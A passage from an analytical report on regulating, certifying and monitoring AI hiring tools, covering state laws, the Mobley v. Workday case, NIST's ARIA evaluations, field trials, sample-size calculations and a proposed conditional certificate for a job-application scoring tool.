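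The new law concentrates on notice, documentation and the rights of people affected by automated decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. BillTrack50 summarises a version from shortly before final passage, which would give companies 60 days to fix a problem and give courts rules for dividing fault in existing kinds of discrimination case. Holland & Knight (2026) note that the law also voids any contract clause in which one party agrees to cover another's liability for that other party's discriminatory use of such technology. A vendor in Colorado therefore can't rely on a clause that makes employers pay for the vendor's own discrimination.

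Other states treat testing as evidence without making it a defence. Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend themselves by arguing that software made the decision. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the state's human rights commission may consider tests for bias but does not have to. Under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, such tests are relevant to a claim or a defence, as are their quality, scope, age and results, and what the employer did about them. This approach seems to best match what a test can establish. A recent test on the employer's own applicants should count for a lot, and for much more than a three-year-old certificate for another version of the software.

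### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications, in a major American case over AI hiring tools. Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

Workday did not employ Mobley or decline to hire him, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first had to decide whether he could sue the company. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that he could if Workday had acted as the employers' agent by doing screening they would otherwise have done. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim, and over 15,000 have joined.

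Workday lost several further arguments in 2026. HR Dive reported in March that Lin had rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law protects only employees, not applicants, from disparate impact. On 22 June she allowed claims under California law to proceed. Workday had argued that its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable. She disagreed because California law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in hiring, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

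On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the collective action, which would leave the applicants to sue individually. According to Mills, the hearing date is 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

Workday denies that they did. Its spokesperson told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". An auditor could check much of this in a laboratory. If confirmed, it would be a good defense against a claim that the software deliberately treated older people differently, but not against a claim of disparate impact, which needs no intent. One plaintiff also alleges that such tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, without data on disability.

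Workday also announced in 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an outside assessment of its work against NIST's framework. The court hasn't had to decide how much weight to give these documents, because its rulings so far have concerned who may sue and for what. The documents could help show that Workday manages AI carefully. But on the age claim, a defendant needs to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and a study of whether the scores predict performance in the jobs concerned would be much more useful for that.

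The dispute over the collective action raises the same problem as certification. The same evidence can help decide thousands of claims if a tool affects older applicants in much the same way at every employer, but the claims may have to be separate if the effect depends on each employer's settings. A vendor that defended itself by stressing those differences would undermine any argument that a single fairness test covers all its customers.

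Liability does not always depend on the final outcome, however. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The employer then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that these promotions did not excuse the test, because each person it screened out had lost a chance at promotion. The impact ratio of a single tool can therefore matter in court even when the employer's overall hiring looks balanced.

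European equality bodies have also judged AI by its results. Napolitano describes two decisions against Facebook's system for showing job advertisements, one by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in February 2025 and one by France's equality regulator in October. In France, women were 93 percent of the people shown advertisements for preschool teachers and 6 percent of those shown advertisements for mechanics, although the advertisers had targeted neither sex. The campaign group Global Witness had found the pattern by checking who saw the advertisements. Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected the French decision and argued that the system reached the people most likely to be interested.

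### Whether the law should protect companies that follow a standard

The first argument for legal protection is predictability. A vendor can't know in advance what every employer will do with its tool, and "reasonable care" gives its engineers little guidance. A standard specifies what to do and what records to keep. This matters most to small companies, which can't afford to argue over the meaning of the law in court.

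Protection can also encourage testing. A vendor that measures an impact ratio of 0.7 has created evidence that rejected applicants could use against it, so a cautious lawyer might advise against measuring. That advice makes less sense if the law protects companies that find and correct their own faults, as Texas law does. There is a precedent in data security, where Ohio has since 2018 given companies a defence to some lawsuits over breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework.

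But a company can follow a good process and still do a great deal of harm. Suppose the scoring tool's vendor and the warehouse company both follow NIST's framework and keep excellent records, and the tool still screens out an unjustified share of older applicants. If those records were a complete defence, the applicants would bear all the harm from the mistake.

A complete defence would also weaken the company's reason to fix the problem. Suppose hiring a recruiter to check low scores would cost the warehouse company $60,000 a year and save it $150,000 in discrimination claims. If a certificate halved the expected claims, the recruiter would still save $75,000, which is more than the cost of hiring one. If the certificate blocked all claims, the recruiter would save nothing, and the company could keep its automatic cut-off.

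The two sides conflict less over a limited defence. A legislature could waive or reduce fines for a company that tested its system, found a fault and corrected it promptly, while leaving injured people free to claim compensation. This would keep much, but not all, of the incentive to test, because applicants could still use the test results in court. Legislators could limit the use of voluntary tests as evidence, but rejected applicants might then lose their best proof.

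## How harms are measured after deployment

To find out how many people an AI system harms, evaluators eventually have to observe it in use. They can watch volunteers try it, turn it on for a small share of customers, compare people who encountered it with people who did not, or follow everyone it affects. The later methods measure the harm more directly but expose more people to it before the results are known.

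### Studies with volunteers

In a realistic user study, researchers give volunteers a system and a task and record what happens. Universities, developers and customers can all run one if they can recruit participants. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots was one such study. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) identifies where the volunteers' answers went wrong. The chatbots nearly always named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario, but did so in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations with volunteers, who often left out symptoms. The volunteers named a relevant condition even less often in their own answers, because they did not always pick out the right suggestion.

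The researchers also tried two methods that did not need volunteers, and neither predicted these failures. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and the models sometimes scored above 80 percent where volunteers using them scored below 20. They also replaced the volunteers with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the volunteers, and their results correlated only weakly with the volunteers'. *ChatBench* (2025) similarly found that a model's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it for mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) describes the evidence on simulated participants as mixed and notes that their responses vary less than those of real people.

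Simulating participants is tempting because studies with real people are slow and expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The study required an ethics board's approval, a secure biology laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

### The ARIA pilot

NIST has tried running user studies alongside laboratory tests in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around a person's diet, or plan a trip. NIST chose these tasks as harmless stand-ins. For example, a spoiler represents private or dangerous information, and an invented landmark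 represents any falsehood that a model states confidently.

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of evaluation. Model testing uses prepared prompts to confirm that an application can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it much as they would at home. NIST says field testing can reveal whether, how often and for whom an interaction contributes to a good or bad effect.

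Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the scoring. Experts mark faults in the conversations, and the human testers complete questionnaires. NIST converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk, and combines the answers to each question. It then combines the questions into one score for the experts and one for the testers, and averages those two. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores. NIST (2025) published these examples:

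| | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Experts' score within field testing | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Testers' score within field testing | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Measured risk was lower in model testing than in field testing for two applications, but much higher for the meal planner. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed the meal planner's faults, that it may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. Missed faults would be worrying, since a person with a nut allergy is in more danger if they overlook an ingredient. But missed faults cannot explain the whole gap, because experts who judged whether the meal planner had broken its rules also scored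 it 5.33 in model testing and 2.50 in field testing.

Taking the highest score is cautious, because good results at one level cannot cancel bad ones at another, but it also means that the meal planner's field test did not affect its overall score. Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the applications because only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers gave opinions, the meal planner's high score came from a small sample, and the scores have no margins of error. In the questionnaire, testers reported how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, which does not show whether anyone fell ill. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the evaluation plan stresses that ARIA is not a certification programme.

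### Effects that take weeks or months

Schwartz and colleagues, several of whom helped design ARIA, want field testing on a much larger scale. They call a system's immediate outputs first-order effects, the longer-term results of using it second-order effects, and broader changes in society third-order effects. A low score for a capable nurse is a first-order effect of the job-application scoring tool. If recruiters gradually stop reading low-scoring applications, that is a second-order effect, which a benchmark cannot detect.

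Under one proposal, evaluators and the people affected would first agree on the problem, the goal and what would probably happen without the evaluation. They would then define vague terms such as "qualified" precisely enough to measure. Hundreds or thousands of people would use the system in a protected setting over days or weeks, with random assignment where possible and the usual safeguards for research on people. Red teamers would look for possible failures, and the field test would measure how often those failures occur in regular use.

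No organisation currently does this for AI in general, so Schwartz and colleagues propose testing hubs with experts from universities, industry and civil society. Companies and agencies would bring questions to the hubs, and members of the public would enrol as testers. The paper does not report results from such a hub. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that people see such work as slow and costly, and that even thousands of participants would not automatically reveal effects on democracy or the workforce. A test lasting several weeks might detect recruiters becoming careless, but it could not show whether the people they hired stayed for a year.

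### Staged release

A company can also release a system to a few real customers first. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes canary testing, in which the company randomly assigns some users to a new version of its software and blocks the release if that version does significantly worse. Unlike volunteers, these users work with their own data and use the product for their own reasons. The method takes little extra work when the software already records its errors, but only someone who controls the release can use it.

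The company will want to check the results constantly so that it can stop early, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, applied ten times as the data come in, has about a 19 percent chance of raising at least one. Sequential tests correct for this. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that Netflix uses one to monitor new releases continuously, with a strict limit on false alarms and automatic rules for stopping.

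This works well for Netflix because its software can log a failed playback immediately. An employer that wanted a similar rule for the scoring tool would have to pay experts to read applications, because no software logs wrongful rejections.

### Randomised field trials

A randomised field trial compares real people who encounter a system with similar people who do not. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then assessed the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer. More of them also started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive.

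A laboratory test could measure whether the voice agent asks sensible questions, but not whether they lead to better hiring. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical glitches also disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews in the trial, and recruiters needed about twice as long to review the notes.

Researchers cannot run a trial like this without an employer's cooperation, but an employer that already plans to introduce a system gradually can choose at random who gets it first. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*, Jabarian says that the recruitment firm in the trial now uses randomisation to deploy its own AI. The main drawback is often how long a trial takes. In the Swedish mammography trial, it took years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

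A successful trial supports only the claim it tested. The 12 percent is an average, so it does not show that every group of applicants benefited. Because people made the final decisions, the result is also poor evidence about software that rejects applicants automatically. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) argue that each broader claim about a hiring system needs new evidence rather than a reinterpretation of an old score. They examined 40 works on AI in recruitment, which they do not present as a representative sample. None evaluated privacy directly, so none evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

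### What NIST learned about monitoring

Trials end, but a system may change or meet new users for as long as it is in use. To find out how organisations monitor AI after release, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025. The first two had 33 federal staff and 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 participants. They sorted monitoring into six categories, which would apply to the scoring tool roughly as follows:

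| Category | Question | Example for the scoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of qualified applicants who score below 50 |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Failed uploads in the busiest month |
| Human factors | Is it clear to people and of high quality? | How often recruiters overrule a score |
| Security | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | CVs with hidden instructions |
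| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Applicants who received no required notice |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | People whom every employer using the tool rejects |

The main gap in methods is the lack of trusted standards for what to measure and how. Even when an organisation knows what to measure, the correct answers may arrive late, cost too much to obtain or never become available. The warehouse company, for example, learns how its new pickers perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed. Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

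Harms are hard to observe after deployment because developers, hosting companies and customers each hold part of the information. Privacy law and commercial contracts may prevent them from combining it. Staff may also use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer cannot see.

Incentives to monitor are also weak. Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and companies that find problems have reasons to keep quiet. Workshop participants also complained of paperwork, and one said that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. These views come from workshops mostly about generative AI and do not show how common each problem is. The incentive problem matters for certification because a certificate that depends on a company's own monitoring may give that company a reason to monitor badly.

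### Incident reports

Incident reporting relies on someone noticing a harm and reporting it to the company, a regulator or a public database. It costs little, and almost anyone can do it. It can also reveal a harm that nobody thought to measure, whereas a trial usually measures outcomes that researchers chose beforehand.

Reports are much less useful for estimating how often a harm occurs. Rao and colleagues found that databases use different criteria, that coverage depends heavily on the news, and that no central body receives reports. Participants were unsure where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Reports also don't include the total number of uses, so ten reports could come from a hundred uses or ten million.

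Many victims also never report the harm. If one in a hundred wrongly rejected applicants complained, the warehouse company would receive about eight complaints a year for its 800 wrongful rejections, and the hospital, with only three, would usually receive none. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a tool is harmless, particularly at a small employer.

### How many applicants it takes

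An employer that tracks outcomes systematically may still have too few cases. Suppose a tool recommends 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, which gives an impact ratio of 0.80. With a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, the number of applicants needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)²,

or about 385.

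Bommasani and colleagues found that 3.57 percent of applicants in the pymetrics data reported being Black. At that rate, an employer would need about 10,800 applicants to get 385 from this group, but the average position drew 2,404 applicants.

Fewer Black applicants are needed if the comparison group is larger. About four times as many applicants reported being white as reported being Black, and at that ratio about 240 Black applicants would be enough. Reaching that number takes about 6,700 applicants in all, in large part because race is missing for 60 percent of them. If everyone had reported their race and the proportions had stayed the same, about 2,700 applicants would have been enough.

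In the current data, an average position would have about 86 Black and 342 white applicants, and a real ten-point gap would be statistically significant only about two times in five. An employer that finds no significant difference has therefore not shown that its tool treats the groups alike. The employer could combine the gaps found within several positions without pooling the applicants, but gaps in opposite directions would still cancel out. The vendor can test for a gap more easily in its laboratory because it can take 385 stored applications from each group.

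### Objections to relying on monitoring

Monitoring finds harm only after someone has suffered it, which is a serious objection to releasing a system to everyone and waiting for complaints. Trying the system on a few people first can greatly reduce the harm. Suppose the tool's error rate at the warehouse company is 20 percent, twice what the vendor measured. If the company applies the automatic cut-off to everyone, it will wrongly reject about 308 people in the first ten weeks. If it applies the cut-off to a random 5 percent of applicants and has experts read all of those applications, the trial will include about 77 qualified people and wrongly reject about 15 of them. That is usually enough to tell an error rate of 20 percent from one of 10 percent. The company could then stop the trial and invite the 15 back.

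The company could avoid even those rejections by having the tool score applications while recruiters decide without seeing the scores. This would measure the tool's errors but not how recruiters behave once they have the scores.

Limited exposure works less well for rare or irreversible harms. If a fault affects one in 1,000 qualified applicants, a trial with 77 of them has about a 7 percent chance of including an affected applicant. An employer cannot take back leaked staff records, so it makes more sense to test the tool's permissions before anyone uses it.

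Monitoring also often lacks a comparison group. If the warehouse company rejects more older applicants after installing the tool, the cause might be the tool, a new manager or a change in who applies. Random assignment solves this where an employer can use it. Otherwise, a company with several sites can introduce the tool at each site at a different time and compare the sites, though this gives weaker evidence.

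Monitoring for discrimination also requires sensitive data. An employer cannot calculate an impact ratio by race without knowing applicants' race, and collecting it creates another file that someone could steal or misuse. Rao and colleagues note that even the times and details in an incident report may help identify a user. An independent body could hold the sensitive data and give the employer only totals with added noise, but the noise would distort the totals most where the numbers are already too small.

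Monitoring can itself be intrusive. To check whether recruiters read applications carefully, an employer could record everything they do on their screens. Reviewing a sample of their decisions would provide most of the same information with much less surveillance.

### A certificate with conditions

In its playbook, NIST advises organisations to set acceptable limits for a system's performance, plan corrections for when the system exceeds them, and decide how often to check it. NIST also considers local evaluation and continuous monitoring necessary. An assessor could include these elements in a certificate. Like a Common Criteria certificate, it would state the conditions under which it is valid, but it would also specify what evidence from the system's use would end its validity.

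Suppose laboratory tests of version 3.1 of the scoring tool establish that it gives low scores to at most 12 percent of qualified people who send typed applications in English. If recruiters catch at least 85 percent of these mistakes, employers will wrongly reject at most 0.12 × 0.15, or 1.8 percent, of qualified applicants. The laboratory supplies the first figure and observation of recruiters supplies the second. The assessor could then certify a limit of 2 percent on these terms:

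- **Conditions of use:** applications are typed and in English, a recruiter reads each one before rejecting anyone, and the tool can open nothing except applications.
- **Expiry:** the certificate ends after 12 months, or sooner if the vendor changes the model.
- **Withdrawal:** the assessor withdraws it if recruiters catch fewer than 85 percent of mistakes in regular checks, if someone connects the tool to other data, or if the employer fails to send a quarterly report.

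The rule about missing reports is meant to stop the employer, which holds most of the evidence, from keeping its certificate by withholding it. The EU's monitoring duties for vendors do not fully solve this problem, because vendors also depend on employers for data.

| | Hospital | Warehouse company | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it meet the conditions? | Yes, if applications are typed and in English | No, because software rejects people before anyone reads their applications | No, because the tool can open staff records |
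| What the certificate supports | At most 6 wrongful rejections among 300 qualified applicants a year | Nothing | Nothing |
| What would have to change | Nothing | Recruiters review low scores, and the vendor tests applications by second-language writers | The bank removes the access, and the vendor tests the ranking near the top |

At the hospital, the main danger is that the recruiter becomes less careful. If the share of mistakes the recruiter catches fell from 90 to 70 percent, wrongful rejections would rise from three a year to nine, and the hospital might never notice. To detect such a decline, the assessor could plant 60 applications a year from invented, well-qualified nurses with artificially low scores, after telling recruiters that such checks will happen. A recruiter who catches 90 percent would advance about 54, and one who catches 70 percent about 42, a difference that would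 be obvious. The certificate would not cover discrimination, because 300 qualified applicants are too few to measure most impact ratios well. To check for discrimination, the hospital would have to rely on the vendor's tests and on results from similar hospitals, with each hospital's figures shown separately.

The warehouse company could qualify for a similar certificate if it hired recruiters to review low scores. If they caught nine mistakes in ten, wrongful rejections would fall from 800 a year to 80. Because about 670 qualified people apply each month, the company would also notice a rising error rate much sooner than the hospital could.

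The bank needs a different claim, because it interviews only the 60 highest scorers and never learns how good the others were. It could give ten of those interviews each year to applicants drawn at random from the rest. If they did as well as the top scorers, the ranking would be adding little. But this comparison would take several years to produce a clear result, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then, so the bank would still depend mostly on laboratory tests of the ranking.
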